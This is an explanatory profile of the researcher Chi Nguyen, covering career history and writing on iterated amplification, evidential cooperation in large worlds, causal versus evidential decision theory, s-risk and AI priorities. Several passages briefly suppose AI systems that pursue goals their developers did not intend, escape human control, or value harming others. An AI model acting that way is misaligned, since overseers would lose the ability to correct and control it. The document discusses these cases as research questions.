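# Chi Nguyen: career and public writing on acausal cooperation and AI

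## Who is Chi Nguyen, and where has Nguyen worked?

Chi Nguyen, also known as Linh Chi Nguyen, is a researcher who writes about decision theory, the study of rational choice, and about how AI systems reason about it. Much of Nguyen's writing concerns acausal interactions, in which agents' choices bear on one another through similarity or prediction, without physical contact. Nguyen's main collaborators are Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper. In August 2026, all three listed Redwood Research, an organisation that studies threats from AI systems, as their affiliation on *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, which they published with Alex Kastner, Joe Benton and Ethan Perez. The index scores AI models on how well they use argument to address questions that experiment or proof cannot practically settle.

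Nguyen came to this research fairly late, after several years of organising and grantmaking.

### Education and the 2019 fellowship

Nguyen says they studied psychology in Freiburg, Germany (2015–2018), then philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford (2018–2021). In the first year at Oxford, Nguyen helped a little to organise EA Oxford, a local group for effective altruism (EA), the movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good. For a few months in 2018, Nguyen also spent some hours a week mentoring local groups for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's groups and events.

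In 2019, Nguyen held a summer fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University centre for research on humanity's long-term prospects. The fellowship led to Nguyen's first long text on AI, *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020). It covers a proposal by Christiano, then at OpenAI, for building AI systems that stay safe as they become very capable. Nguyen had no background in machine learning, computer science or AI safety, and spent about four weeks on the text. It appeared a year later, without the corrections Nguyen had meant to make.

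Christiano's method alternates two steps. Amplification makes a weak AI system more capable but slower by having it split a hard question into easier ones, give these to copies of itself and combine their answers. Distillation then trains a faster system to imitate the group, with some loss of ability. In Nguyen's notation, amplification raises a system's ability from X to X + a and distillation lowers it to X + a − d, so a round is useful only if a is larger than d. Nguyen's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, which searched through possible moves, learned from the search which moves were worth considering, and used what it had learned to guide the next search.

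The safety argument depends on the order of the steps. The amplified system is stronger than the one in training and can oversee it, so in principle no overseer has to judge something more capable than itself. Nguyen pointed out that this assumes many weak systems working together can supervise a system stronger than any one of them. The aim is an AI system that tries to do what its user wants and always leaves the user able to correct it, a property that Christiano and others call corrigibility.

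To ask whether amplification could work even in principle, Christiano used an idealised case in which a person can delegate parts of a task to copies of herself, who can delegate to further copies without limit. Nguyen considered this one of the agenda's main contributions and thought that, without it or another promising way to amplify, the value of the whole agenda was unclear. One objection is that some tasks may not be divisible. Nine people cannot complete a pregnancy in one month, and Nguyen suspected that writing poetry or finding a mathematical proof might be similar. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected that if modest parts can interact to produce great intelligence, correctable parts might also interact to produce an uncorrectable whole.

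A third worry, which Nguyen took from the researcher Wei Dai, is that an AI system might become very good at tasks with plenty of data and feedback, such as engineering, but remain poor at moral philosophy, which arguably offers little of either. In 2026, Cooper and colleagues start from much the same concern. They write that models tend to be worse at tasks that nobody can check by experiment or proof, and that reducing the risks of AI involves many such tasks.

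Nguyen concluded that iterated amplification might fail or even produce unsafe AI, might yield useful tools for building safer systems, or might become the blueprint for a safe and powerful one. The text is less reliable on the objections than on the method, because Christiano reviewed only the first third to half of it. Nguyen included Christiano's comments word for word, even those that contradicted the main text. For instance, Nguyen wrote that the design should prevent catastrophic mistakes, and Christiano replied that it was meant only to prevent intentional catastrophic actions. The LessWrong moderator who added the post to the site's curated selection found this more useful than a fully correct version, because readers could see a natural misreading next to its correction.

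### Grantmaking and the Center on Long-Term Risk

In 2020 Nguyen did some research for 1 Day Sooner, an organisation that represents volunteers in human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect participants to test a vaccine. The research was about challenge trials for Covid vaccines. In 2021 Nguyen was a guest manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund, which funds projects that support the effective altruism movement.

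Nguyen then worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London charity that works to reduce s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) defines these as scenarios that lock a significant fraction of future sentient beings into intense misery. CLR expects that such an outcome would most likely involve very advanced AI, and most of its research at the time dealt with preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems. It also had a smaller programme on acausal cooperation. Nguyen later took up that subject, but describes the job at CLR as hiring, community building and grantmaking on s-risk.

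Nguyen became a manager of the CLR Fund during 2021, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*. The fund pays for research and study by people outside the Center. On 1 February 2022, Nguyen, posting as Chi on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, invited applications for research jobs and summer fellowships at the Center. In autumn 2022, a notice on the same forum, *Open position*, advertised for a community manager to work with Nguyen and the notice's author.

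According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's full advert, *Open Position*, the work included introductory fellowships, calls with students and professionals who were considering a career in the field, retreats, and applications to the fund. The new hire would be the third full member of the team. During 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk ran two introductory fellowships with seven participants each, a summer fellowship for nine people and a retreat for 33, and its staff spoke individually with more than 150 people. It estimated that five to ten of these people might turn out to be really valuable to the community.

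Nguyen had left the staff of the Center on Long-Term Risk by the time it published a team list that includes the 2023 summer fellows among its former fellows. Nguyen was appointed a trustee on 18 January 2022, according to the Charity Commission's register entry for England and Wales, *Trustees CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK*, and is still one of six trustees listed on the Center's *Team* page. Trustees choose the Center's leadership, settle its most serious internal conflicts and advise on strategy. Nguyen's profile gives no dates for the staff job or the later move to Redwood, and no reason for getting involved in effective altruism.

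### Independent research and the dispute it rests on

After working at the Center, Nguyen began independent research. In February 2024, Nguyen started publishing posts on evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the proposal that people should benefit the values of distant reasoners who are similar to them, because doing so is evidence that those reasoners do the same. Whether this makes sense depends on an older philosophical dispute about what makes a choice rational.

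Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, CDT differs from its rival in requiring that an outcome's probability depend on the act causally, not merely evidentially. Evidential decision theory (EDT) drops that requirement and recommends the act whose performance would be the best news about the outcome, whether or not the act causes that outcome.

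The two lead to different choices in a prisoner's dilemma against a near copy of oneself. Suppose two players in separate rooms can each either take $1 or have $3 sent to the other. If both send, each receives $3. If both take, each receives $1. If one takes and the other sends, the taker receives $4 and the sender nothing. A follower of CDT reasons that their choice can't affect the copy's. Taking gets them $1 more whatever the copy does, so they conclude that they should take.

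A follower of EDT considers what each choice would reveal about the copy's choice. If the copy is similar enough to make the same choice nine times out of ten, sending is evidence that $3 is coming, and its expected value is 0.9 × $3, or $2.70. Taking is evidence that the copy is taking too, and its expected value is 0.9 × $1 plus 0.1 × $4, or $1.30. A follower of EDT would therefore send. With these payoffs, they would send as long as the chance of a match is above two thirds and take if it is lower.

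Philosophers call a decision Newcomb-like when others have predicted or mirrored the choice, so that CDT and EDT can disagree. In Newcomb's problem, a clear box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds $1 million if a reliable predictor foresaw that the chooser would take only the closed box, and nothing otherwise. CDT advises taking both boxes, since their contents are already fixed, while EDT advises taking only the closed one. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, grants that people who follow EDT tend to end up far richer in this situation, but denies that their wealth vindicates the theory, because the success does not carry over to other kinds of problem.

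Cooper and colleagues ask AI models decision-theory questions about situations in which someone has accurately predicted the model's behaviour or the model is dealing with near copies of itself. These situations are mostly thought experiments for humans, but AI models can actually face them. Many instances of one model can run at the same time, and a developer can observe how the model behaves in a test before it meets the real case.

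### Oesterheld, Cooper and conceptual research

Oesterheld wrote most of those questions. He was a researcher at CLR from 2016 to 2018 and then did a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, where he was assistant director of a lab on cooperation between AI systems. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers where he has been a mentor, lists him at Redwood. He is best known for originating ECL and for his work with the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave none of them worse off.

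Cooper joined CLR as a summer fellow in 2020 and was one of its three research leads by early 2022. Cooper mainly studied how far ECL should change people's views about which problems to work on. Cooper and Nguyen became managers of the CLR Fund in the same year. For the 2026 index, Cooper rated nearly all of the arguments in its largest component and checked all of Oesterheld's questions.

Nguyen had often felt confused about what to do when attempting conceptual research, so in 2024 Nguyen interviewed Oesterheld about how he gets his ideas. *How to do conceptual research* (2024), Nguyen's write-up of the interview, reconstructs how three of those ideas originated.

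The first idea, surrogate goals, took Oesterheld the longest. A surrogate goal is an extra aim that a party gives its AI system so that an opponent will direct threats at something the party does not really care about. Over two years, Oesterheld had spent the equivalent of six months' full-time work on a bargaining problem between two factions with powerful AI. Much of that time went into narrow projects, including one on moral advocacy in China, whose value he may have doubted even then. But on most days he also returned to the broad problem, on walks or in discussion, and usually repeated the same arguments. He was doing this in a conversation with the researcher Tobias Baumann when he realized that altering an AI system's values for bargaining advantage need not be bad for the other side. Oesterheld thinks he would have missed the idea if he had refused to revisit familiar arguments.

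Oesterheld came up with ECL within about a day. He had read some decision theory and had just discussed acausal interactions on a call with two people from the Foundational Research Institute, as CLR was then called. The idea still seems fairly obvious to him, and he suspects he had the right few concepts in mind at once. The paper took another two years, and in hindsight he would have spent less of that time on technical sub-questions.

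He reached the third idea, decision auctions, by asking how to build an agent that follows EDT. One existing approach resembled a prediction market, so he read the economics of prediction markets and found a paper with a suitable formal framework. The paper's method relied on random choice, so it wouldn't work for an EDT agent. Oesterheld and Conitzer extended the framework to develop decision auctions.

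It would be hard to derive a method from this, because one idea followed months of work and another a single phone call. Nguyen also asked about ideas that had succeeded, so we can't tell how often the same habits lead nowhere. Oesterheld is unsure how much it matters to be immersed in a problem, although he estimates that research is at the back of his mind for perhaps a quarter of his free evening time. He is more certain that researchers need to keep asking what a project is for. He warns that they can easily spend a long time on technical questions that are in roughly the right area but turn out to be irrelevant. Since he came to expect advanced AI sooner, he has also preferred work with a shorter and more concrete route to a result.

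Nguyen's own work moved in that direction after the interview. A joint dataset for testing AI models on Newcomb-like problems appeared in December 2024, and a first collection of material on conceptual reasoning followed in November 2025. Nguyen still asks on LessWrong to hear from anyone interested in putting research on acausal cooperation into practice.

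## How does Nguyen think agents that never interact could cooperate?

Evidential cooperation in large worlds extends the prisoner's dilemma against a near copy to agents so far apart that they can never affect each other. Oesterheld proposed it in his 2017 paper *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. In February 2024, Nguyen and Will Aldred published a shorter explainer with an appendix, then answered common objections in an FAQ.

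### From copies to strangers

*Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*, a draft by Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil that differs little from the final explainer, begins with a prisoner's dilemma between two identical computer programs, which are certain to make the same choice. (AGIs, or artificial general intelligences, are AI systems with broad abilities at or above the human level.) A person facing a copy who differs only in shoe colour can be almost as confident that their choices will match. As the differences become more important, one player's choice is weaker evidence of the other's.

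Nguyen and colleagues define acausal influence as the amount by which one agent's choice changes the probability of another's without causing it. It varies by decision, so two agents may be closely linked in one choice and hardly at all in another.

The explainer next argues that the universe probably contains a great many agents. Space may be infinite, or far larger than the part we can observe. Many cosmologists also accept eternal inflation, on which our universe is one bubble among many, and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics implies a growing number of parallel branches. ECL needs only one of these to be true. But if the universe is large but finite, intelligent life might be too rare, and the explainer's co-authors disagree about whether there would be enough agents. They think anyone who is unsure should give more weight to larger possible universes, because a choice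 has more influence there.

One reader objected that measurements of a finite region can never show that the universe is infinite. Aldred replied that they could in principle show that space is negatively curved, which would normally imply an infinite universe, although present measurements do not show this curvature. The reader was not persuaded that nearby curvature tells us about the whole universe. The disagreement matters less for ECL because the argument requires very many agents but not infinitely many.

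Cooperation also depends on some of these strangers reasoning as we do. Nguyen and colleagues expect some convergence. If there is one correct way to reason, capable agents should tend towards it, and if there isn't, successful agents may still have settled on similar methods because those methods work. Some of these agents will conclude that they should cooperate with near copies, think through the implications and arrive at something like ECL. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that others dispute this step.

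Distant agents will have different options from ours, and the ones we can help may be unable to help us. The explainer addresses both problems with an example of three agents who know that they reason very similarly. A can benefit B, B can benefit C, and C can benefit A, but no two can benefit each other. A benefits B by clapping her hands. If A thinks of her options as clapping or doing nothing, her choice seems to have little to do with anyone else's. If she thinks of them as giving money or keeping it, she faces the same choice as the other two, and giving is evidence that they will give as well, so she has reason to help B even though B cannot repay her.

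Influence may also run in only one direction. Suppose Alice's choice influences Bob's, Bob's influences Charlie's, and Charlie's influences Alice's. Nguyen and Aldred think Alice should benefit Charlie, the agent who influences her. If everyone follows that rule, Bob, whose choice Alice influences, benefits her. If Alice benefited Bob instead, and Bob did the same by benefiting Charlie, she would gain nothing.

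Cooperation is only useful if the agents want different things. People in the parallel branches most like ours would probably choose as we do, but they also share most of our values, so they would largely do what we want anyway. The explainer illustrates the possible gains with an example from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. One society cares most about individual happiness, and its people are often solitary. Another cares about meaningful relationships, and its people often suffer for them. The first could add meaningful relationships without losing much happiness, and the second could presumably do something similar in return. If each spent 10% of its time on the other's values, both would prefer the result.

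Nguyen and colleagues conclude that we should plausibly adopt a general policy of benefiting the values of other agents who practise ECL whenever we can do so more efficiently than we can benefit our own.

### When a compromise is worth its cost

The explainer tests this policy with a simple model. There are a million agents, 10,000 of whom share the values of the agent making the choice. Each agent can take $1 for its own values or have $3 divided equally among the values of all million agents. The agent's choice raises the probability that each other agent chooses likewise, by 0.002 for agents with the same values and by 0.001 for agents with different values. The table shows the expected amount that goes to the agent's values.

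| Source of the money | If the agent takes $1 | If the agent shares $3 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own choice | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| The other 9,999 agents with the same values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| The 990,000 agents with different values | $0.00 | $29.70 |
| Total | $21.00 | $30.33 |

Sharing is the better choice, and almost all of its value comes from strangers. Halving both kinds of influence would not change this, because in a population this large the result depends on their ratio. With these payoffs, sharing is worthwhile if the influence on an agent with different values is more than about a third of the influence on an agent with the same values. Adding more strangers does not lower this threshold, because each would divide the $3 among more people.

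In the explainer, Nguyen and colleagues describe the real ratio as highly contested and take no position on it, though Nguyen personally thinks it is high enough for ECL to be worth practising. They also list limits of the model. It ignores the possibility that more varied agents have more to offer one another, which in some models changes how the share of like-minded agents affects the result. It also assumes that everyone's situation is similar enough for their choices to be linked, although a very small group might gain too little from cooperation to take part.

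A smaller example, not Nguyen's, shows the role of evidence more clearly. Suppose an agent can choose a selfish project, worth 10 to its own values and 0 to those of one distant agent, or a compromise worth 7 to each. The distant agent has the same two options. Let *p* be the probability that the distant agent compromises if the first agent does, and *q* the probability that it compromises if the first agent does not. For the first agent, compromising has an expected value of 7 + 7*p* and the selfish project 10 + 7*q*, so compromising is better when *p* − *q* is greater than 3/7, or about 0.43.

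If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, the compromise is worth 12.6 and the selfish project 11.4. If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.4, the compromise is worth only 11.2 and the selfish project 12.8, even though the two agents' choices are still linked. A follower of CDT would use the same probability in both sums and so would never compromise.

### What people and AI systems should do

Nobody today can work out what a particular alien civilisation wants, and an agent that tries to help others without knowing their values may achieve very little. Nguyen and colleagues think we can still make some broad guesses. Agents who practise ECL probably prefer more resources to fewer. They also care about what happens far away, so they are more likely to value happiness or the absence of suffering than a local institution such as the traditional family. Nguyen and colleagues are less confident of this for AI systems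 whose goals differ from what their developers intended, because such systems could value almost anything.

Nguyen and Aldred therefore recommend that humans leave the details to the future. For now, they think people should prefer actions that advance a wide range of values while sacrificing little of their own, and take a somewhat more pluralistic view of morality than they otherwise would.

Their main practical conclusion is that future AI systems should be cooperative towards other value systems. They would want this even of an AI system that didn't act as its developers intended, because it could still benefit distant agents, and some agents who reason in the same way would then benefit our values. Working towards such systems is also a way to practise ECL now. It places humanity among the civilisations that try to cooperate, all of which gain from those that succeed. The effort has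 to be genuine, since a half-hearted attempt would be evidence that similar civilisations are doing the same.

They give several reasons for not postponing the work. Humanity may lose control of its AI systems, the people in charge may not want the systems to consider ECL, or the systems may make serious errors when they first think about it. These reasons are weaker if future people and AI systems will all reach the same view of decision theory regardless of what happens now. They also acknowledge in the FAQ that the work could reduce the chances of aligning AI with human intentions.

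It is less clear what the work would consist of. A commenter on LessWrong argued that decision theory has too many open problems for people to choose a theory for AI systems, and that it would be better to make the systems good at philosophy and let them choose. Nguyen agreed with much of this, and added that two reasons for not working on ECL full-time were a lack of exciting ideas for interventions and a lack of technical expertise. But Nguyen didn't want readers to conclude that good ideas were impossible.

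### Very small influences and very large numbers

A common objection to ECL is that it resembles Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff dictates what someone does. Nguyen and Aldred reply that a small influence on each agent can add up to an almost certain influence on many. They cite Oesterheld's comparison with a box of a million balls. If each ball has an independent one in a thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains quite a few blue ones.

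This reply works only if the influences are at least partly independent. If there were a small chance of influencing everyone and a large chance of influencing no one, the objection would still hold. It would also apply to people who are nearly certain of CDT but practise ECL because the stakes would be so much higher if EDT were true. Nguyen and Aldred are also uncomfortable with that kind of wager, but think nobody should be that confident of CDT.

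Infinite worlds cause a different problem. If infinitely many copies of an agent each gain $1, the total is infinite, and by standard arithmetic it is no larger if each gains $2. ECL could then give no reason to prefer the better outcome. Nguyen and Aldred answer in the FAQ that infinity causes problems for every ethical view that considers the whole universe, and that several leading proposals for comparing infinite outcomes do rank the $2 outcome higher. They say they have not spent much time on the question, and no existing proposal is fully satisfactory.

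Some people may not care what happens in places they can never reach, a point Nguyen accepted when a reader raised it. ECL assumes that an agent cares about distant events in roughly the same way as nearby ones, so it has much less practical relevance for people who don't.

### Do agents mostly resemble those who share their values?

In real choices, agents have to work out which actions count as cooperating. Two agents may disagree about this, or about how much each should give, because they have different ideas of what counts as doing nothing. Nguyen and Aldred mention an argument in unpublished work that this problem is severe enough to make ECL irrelevant.

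They are more optimistic because they think all the agents face one abstract decision, whether to commit to benefiting the combined values of everyone who practises ECL. If that commitment is possible and natural enough for many agents to think of, it doesn't matter that they will carry it out differently. A commenter on the FAQ, who credited Cooper with pointing this out, called the claim crucial to how common and relevant ECL is. The commenter found it not totally implausible but was unconvinced, and was puzzled that ECL advocates had not emphasised it more.

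Anthony DiGiovanni, who had given feedback on drafts of both the explainer and the FAQ, later challenged the claimed correlation between the choices of agents with different values. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) outlines a model of decision-making in which agents' choices are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. DiGiovanni doubts that ECL can guide the actions of humans or early AI systems, and thinks it probably can't guide those of advanced superintelligences either.

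The example with payoffs of 10 and 7 shows how much damage this could do. If the first agent has a copy that shares its values and always makes the same choice, their values gain 20 when both are selfish and 14 when both compromise, before counting anything from the distant agent. Compromising is then better only if 14 + 7*p* is greater than 20 + 7*q*, so *p* − *q* must be greater than 6/7, or about 0.86. A second perfect copy would raise the threshold to 9/7, which *p* − *q* cannot exceed because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

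The distant side may have copies too. If there are two agents on each side, and the first agent's choice is equally strong evidence about both of the distant ones, the threshold falls back to 3/7. With large and equal numbers on both sides, cooperating is better only if the influence on agents with different values is more than 3/7 of the influence on agents with the same values. An influence of 0.9 on like-minded agents would therefore require an influence of at least 0.39 on the others. In the explainer's model, where the threshold is about a third, the result would reverse if the influence on like-minded agents were four times as strong as the influence on strangers. Taking the $1 would still bring in $21, while sharing would bring in only about $15.50.

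If DiGiovanni is right about the correlations, someone could accept EDT and a vast universe and still have no reason to compromise. The explainer's argument that capable agents come to reason alike is not enough to answer this, because it does not show that their values have little effect on how alike they are. A shared abstract commitment is a better answer, since agents with different values would then face the same decision. But nobody has measured these correlations, and it is hard to see how anyone could for civilisations beyond our reach, so Nguyen's view that the ratio is high enough remains a judgement.

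Research on the question has continued on a small scale. In 2024, Nguyen and Aldred knew of no organisation devoted to ECL and suggested that the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) might be the best place to look for a job in the field. CLR writes in its *Overview* of work on the subject that ECL is not currently one of its research priorities. It does not say that it has rejected the idea, and it includes DiGiovanni's article among its research.

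### Which decision theory does Nguyen favour?

In September 2026, Nguyen returned to the assumption behind this in *An opinionated primer on Causal Decision Theory (CDT) and Evidential Decision Theory (EDT)*. A shorter post, *Acausal interactions: What they are, why they matter, and what to do about them*, appeared the same night, and a video, *Why acausal dynamics are important*, followed on 2 October. These pieces widen the subject from ECL to acausal interactions in general.

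Acausal trade usually means that one agent does something for another on the condition that the other does something in return, with each predicting or simulating what the other will do. ECL requires no such bargain, only that one agent's choice is evidence about another's. In the comments on the FAQ, a reader doubted that the two were distinct, because an agent practising ECL must also ask whether the correlation survives its own reasoning about the correlation. Nguyen admitted to being confused about the exact relationship, but suggested one difference: trading partners usually want to verify that the other is cooperating, which ECL does not require.

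Nguyen's published work argues more clearly against CDT than for any one alternative. The explainer assumes that it is rational to cooperate with near copies, and the FAQ doesn't choose among the theories that support this. Sylvester Kollin's survey of the arguments in the FAQ includes a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Let P be the claim that the past has already determined that an agent will take Bet 2. Bet 1 pays 10 if P is true and loses 1 if it is false. Bet 2 pays 1 if P is true and loses 10 if it is false. Ahmed argues that CDT must recommend Bet 1 because it pays more whether or not P is true. Yet anyone who takes Bet 1 can be confident that P is false and that they will lose 1, while anyone who takes Bet 2 can expect to win 1.

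EDT also has awkward cases. Suppose smoking is harmless, but whatever makes people smoke also causes cancer. Smoking would then be evidence of a higher cancer risk, so EDT seems to advise against it, although most people think that someone who enjoys smoking should smoke in this case. Defenders reply that the person already feels the desire to smoke, and once they know this, they learn nothing more about their health from the act. A similar point could weaken ECL, because an agent who already knows its own inclinations may learn less about distant agents from its final choice.

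A reader of the FAQ objected that thought experiments are almost never evidence, and that saying CDT "falls short" because of them was far too strong. The reader argued that they show at most that CDT, under certain assumptions, gives advice some people dislike. The FAQ acknowledges that many academic philosophers support CDT, and concludes only that high confidence in the theory is unjustified.

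Functional decision theory (FDT) might offer another basis for ECL. Under FDT, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including in its copies. Applying FDT requires saying what would follow if a program produced an output that it does not in fact produce. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, jessicata (2026) argues that such questions have no well-defined answer, so FDT itself is ill-defined. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who originated FDT, had described a related difficulty as perhaps the largest open problem in the study of the theory. If jessicata is right, ECL could not rest on FDT but could still rest on EDT, which requires only the probability of the other agents' choices given one's own.

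Nguyen, Oesterheld and Cooper worry more about AI systems following CDT than about them following rival theories, because they think CDT systems would be worse at cooperating and that others could exploit them. They also expect CDT to persist, because an agent that follows it will want its successors to follow it too, and greater intelligence would not necessarily change the agent's mind. The same is true of other decision theories, so they want people and AI systems to think carefully about decision theory before any one theory becomes entrenched.

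## What does Nguyen think AI safety should work on besides human control of AI?

In March 2024, about a week after the ECL explainer, Nguyen published *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI*, which lists decision theory among other areas of work. The post came out of years of conversations, and Nguyen meant it as a quick summary of existing ideas, not a rigorous report.

Nguyen argues for looking beyond control partly because people who control very powerful AI may still use it badly. Nguyen doubts that the wisest and most moral people will end up in charge, and cites factory farming as an example of the needless harm humanity already causes. If people lose control, the AI's values still matter, because it might encounter other intelligent life and treat it well or cruelly. Nguyen's best guess was that futures without human control deserve less effort, but that guess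 had often changed.

Many researchers aim for obedient AI partly because obedience seems much easier to train than goodness. Nguyen suspected that some good traits might be about as easy to train as obedience, so developers could try to train several and hope that at least one lasts.

### The 2024 list

Nguyen thought everything on the main list was plausibly very important and urgent, but was much surer of some items than others. The call for surveys at the end was an afterthought.

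| Kind of work | Reason for it | Nguyen's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI systems, and the people who rely on them, wiser | People in control of AI could still make lasting moral mistakes | Probably the top priority if good methods existed; unclear whether it helps if humans lose control |
| Improving how AI systems reason about decision theory and about what observers can infer from their own existence | This reasoning affects how they handle acausal interactions, including ECL | Plausibly urgent, but "extremely confusing" |
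| Giving AI systems preferences that are easy to satisfy | Other civilisations could cooperate with them more easily | Hopeful about simple methods, though any one of them would probably fail |
| Safe Pareto improvements | Bargaining can end in an outcome that both sides dislike | Plausibly urgent; defers to CLR on experiments |
| Preventing spite in AI systems | An uncontrolled system might value harming others | Mostly defers to earlier work |
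| Avoiding harm from training methods | Almost succeeding at safety could be worse than not trying | Possibly very tractable; unsure how realistic the danger is |
| Keeping malevolent people away from powerful AI | They could misuse it | Confident of the danger; fairly optimistic about teaching key staff to recognise such people |
| Surveying the public about AI | Strategists rely on guesses about how people will react | An "unconfident rant" |

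Nguyen uses "wisdom" to mean careful moral reflection and philosophical caution more than skill at forecasting. Much of the work might be governance, but Nguyen had no great ideas for it, so the post concentrates on the AI systems themselves. Developers could prepare them for difficult philosophy in general, improve their reasoning on a few important topics, or steer them towards particular answers. Nguyen thought general preparation would achieve the most but was the hardest to do, while steering was the most feasible but perhaps a last resort.

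Nguyen thinks one important topic is when not to learn something. In Nguyen's example, Alice and Bob might each lose all their money, and they can agree beforehand to share what is left if one of them does. If Alice finds out in advance whether she will lose hers, she will accept the deal only if she is going to lose. Bob should therefore refuse if he knows that she has looked. Alice can usually hide that she has looked, but Nguyen thinks this would be very difficult in acausal cooperation. A civilisation with powerful AI could then ruin its chances of cooperating by learning too much too quickly. Nguyen was researching this problem at the time on an Astra fellowship.

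Nguyen uses "fussiness" to mean how hard an agent's preferences are to satisfy, but found no single best definition of it. An agent that cares only about its immediate surroundings will not mind what distant civilisations do, but they have little to offer it. An agent that cares about the whole universe is easier to trade with but also easier to upset. Risk aversion looked more promising, because an agent that would rather keep what it has than gamble on getting everything has less reason to fight. Nguyen expected few people to object to training AI systems to be risk-averse.

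The clearest example of the worry about almost succeeding is what Nguyen calls a sign flip, where a system pursues the opposite of what people want. Nguyen imagines an executive whose AI system follows five pages of instructions in which someone has typed "fewest" instead of "most". A system that understands human values very well could do more damage with such an instruction than a system with a random goal. OpenAI had reported causing a sign flip by accident while training GPT-2, an early language model. Nguyen thought developers would normally notice such an obvious fault during training, and suggested that they also check users' standing instructions automatically.

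Spite could arise from ideas of justice, which people admire. Many of these ideas include punishment for its own sake, and an AI system might learn from them to value suffering. Nguyen reported that GPT-4 had recommended 6.3 billion years of solitary confinement for a resurrected Hitler, but acknowledged that the example was cherry-picked. A commenter asked why the post singled out spite, since cruel and callous traits tend to occur together in humans and might do so in AI systems. The commenter also proposed adding ideological fanaticism to the list.

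Nguyen had an earlier interest in malevolent people, and in late 2020 started a project on them with David Althaus and a co-author named Clare. The resulting paper, *What is malevolence?*, argues that people with worrying levels of malevolent traits are common enough, and likely enough to gain and keep power, to affect the long-term future. Nguyen moved on to other topics before it was finished. Althaus decided in 2023 to complete it and posted it in October 2024.

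### Why the worst futures may deserve more weight

Several of these priorities are about preventing terrible futures rather than achieving excellent ones. A few weeks earlier, posting as Chi, Nguyen had argued for more attention to s-risk in *Complexity of value but not disvalue implies more focus on s-risk* (2024). The post is a response to people who give s-risk less attention because they think the best things are about as good as the worst things are bad.

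Many people believe that the most valuable lives combine things like love, friendship, beauty and meaning, and that a universe full of drugged rats would be far less valuable than one full of such lives. Many of them also believe that extreme pain is simple and extremely bad. Nguyen thinks complex experiences plausibly need more computation, and so more energy, than simple ones. If so, the same amount of energy could produce more disvalue than value, and the worst futures could be much worse than the best are good.

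Suppose the best life is as good as the worst life is bad, but takes ten times as much energy. With the same energy, the worst future would be ten times as bad as the best future is good. A reader called River objected that expected happiness and suffering matter, not the extremes. In this example, the best future would still outweigh the worst if it were more than ten times as likely. Chi agreed, and replied that the argument was only about the extremes and couldn't settle whether to work on s-risk. Even so, reducing the chance of the worst future by one percentage point would be worth ten times as much as if the worst future were only as bad as the best is good.

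Another reader, calebp, questioned whether disvalue is simpler, since hostility and hatred seem no less complicated than friendship and love. MichaelStJules answered that complicated evils may well exist, but almost everyone also accepts a simple one, extreme suffering, and there is no comparable agreement about a simple good. Many people think happiness is worth less if it rests on a deception, such as a simulated partner with no feelings, but few would think agony less bad for that reason. Lukas Gloor similarly argued that more dystopia than utopia fits into the same space, because a dystopia can be repetitive and solitary while a utopia needs real relationships between real minds.

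These answers should persuade people who value authenticity. They give someone who thinks simple pleasure is as good as anything else no reason to worry more about s-risk, because simple pleasure may need no more energy than pain. A reader raised a more serious challenge in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Complexity of value but not disvalue implies more focus on s-risk*. The reader suspected that complex goods contain more total value than simple goods or evils, because joy and satisfaction had lasted longer in the reader's own life than simple pleasures and pains. If complex goods are valuable enough to make up for the extra energy they use, the asymmetry disappears. One person's introspection is weak evidence for this, but Nguyen had no measurements either.

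Nguyen's second argument is from moral uncertainty. People who aren't sure how happiness compares with suffering usually suspect that the worst suffering is more extreme than the greatest happiness, and Nguyen called the opposite view extremely rare. Someone who is 70% confident that the two are equal and 30% confident that suffering is three times as extreme should, on average, give suffering 1.6 times the weight of happiness. A LessWrong reader responded by citing a survey by the blog Slate Star Codex, in which about 10% of respondents preferred a gamble between heaven and hell, with less than even odds of heaven, to certain oblivion. That is too many for the opposite view to be extremely rare. But 6% also preferred certain hell to not existing, so it is hard to know how seriously to take the answers.

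Nguyen was less sure of an argument about preferences. If satisfying any preference makes the world better, it might be ideal to create huge numbers of people who crave green cubes and then give them green cubes. Nguyen found this bizarre, but thought it would be bad to create such people and withhold the cubes. One way to accept both judgements is to count only the frustrated preferences of future people, which again puts more weight on bad futures. Nguyen acknowledged many other ways to deal with the problem.

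### Examining goals before anyone can build to them

Giving an AI system exactly the goal its developers chose could also lead to a terrible future. An alignment target is the goal or set of values that developers try to give a powerful system. In *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, Cederborg and Nguyen (2024) want researchers to ask, for each proposed target, what would happen if a system that acts independently of human orders successfully pursued it. Most of the ideas are Thomas Cederborg's. Nguyen mainly tried to make them clearer, had not thought deeply about many of them and disagreed with some details, so the post is weaker evidence of Nguyen's priorities than the March list.

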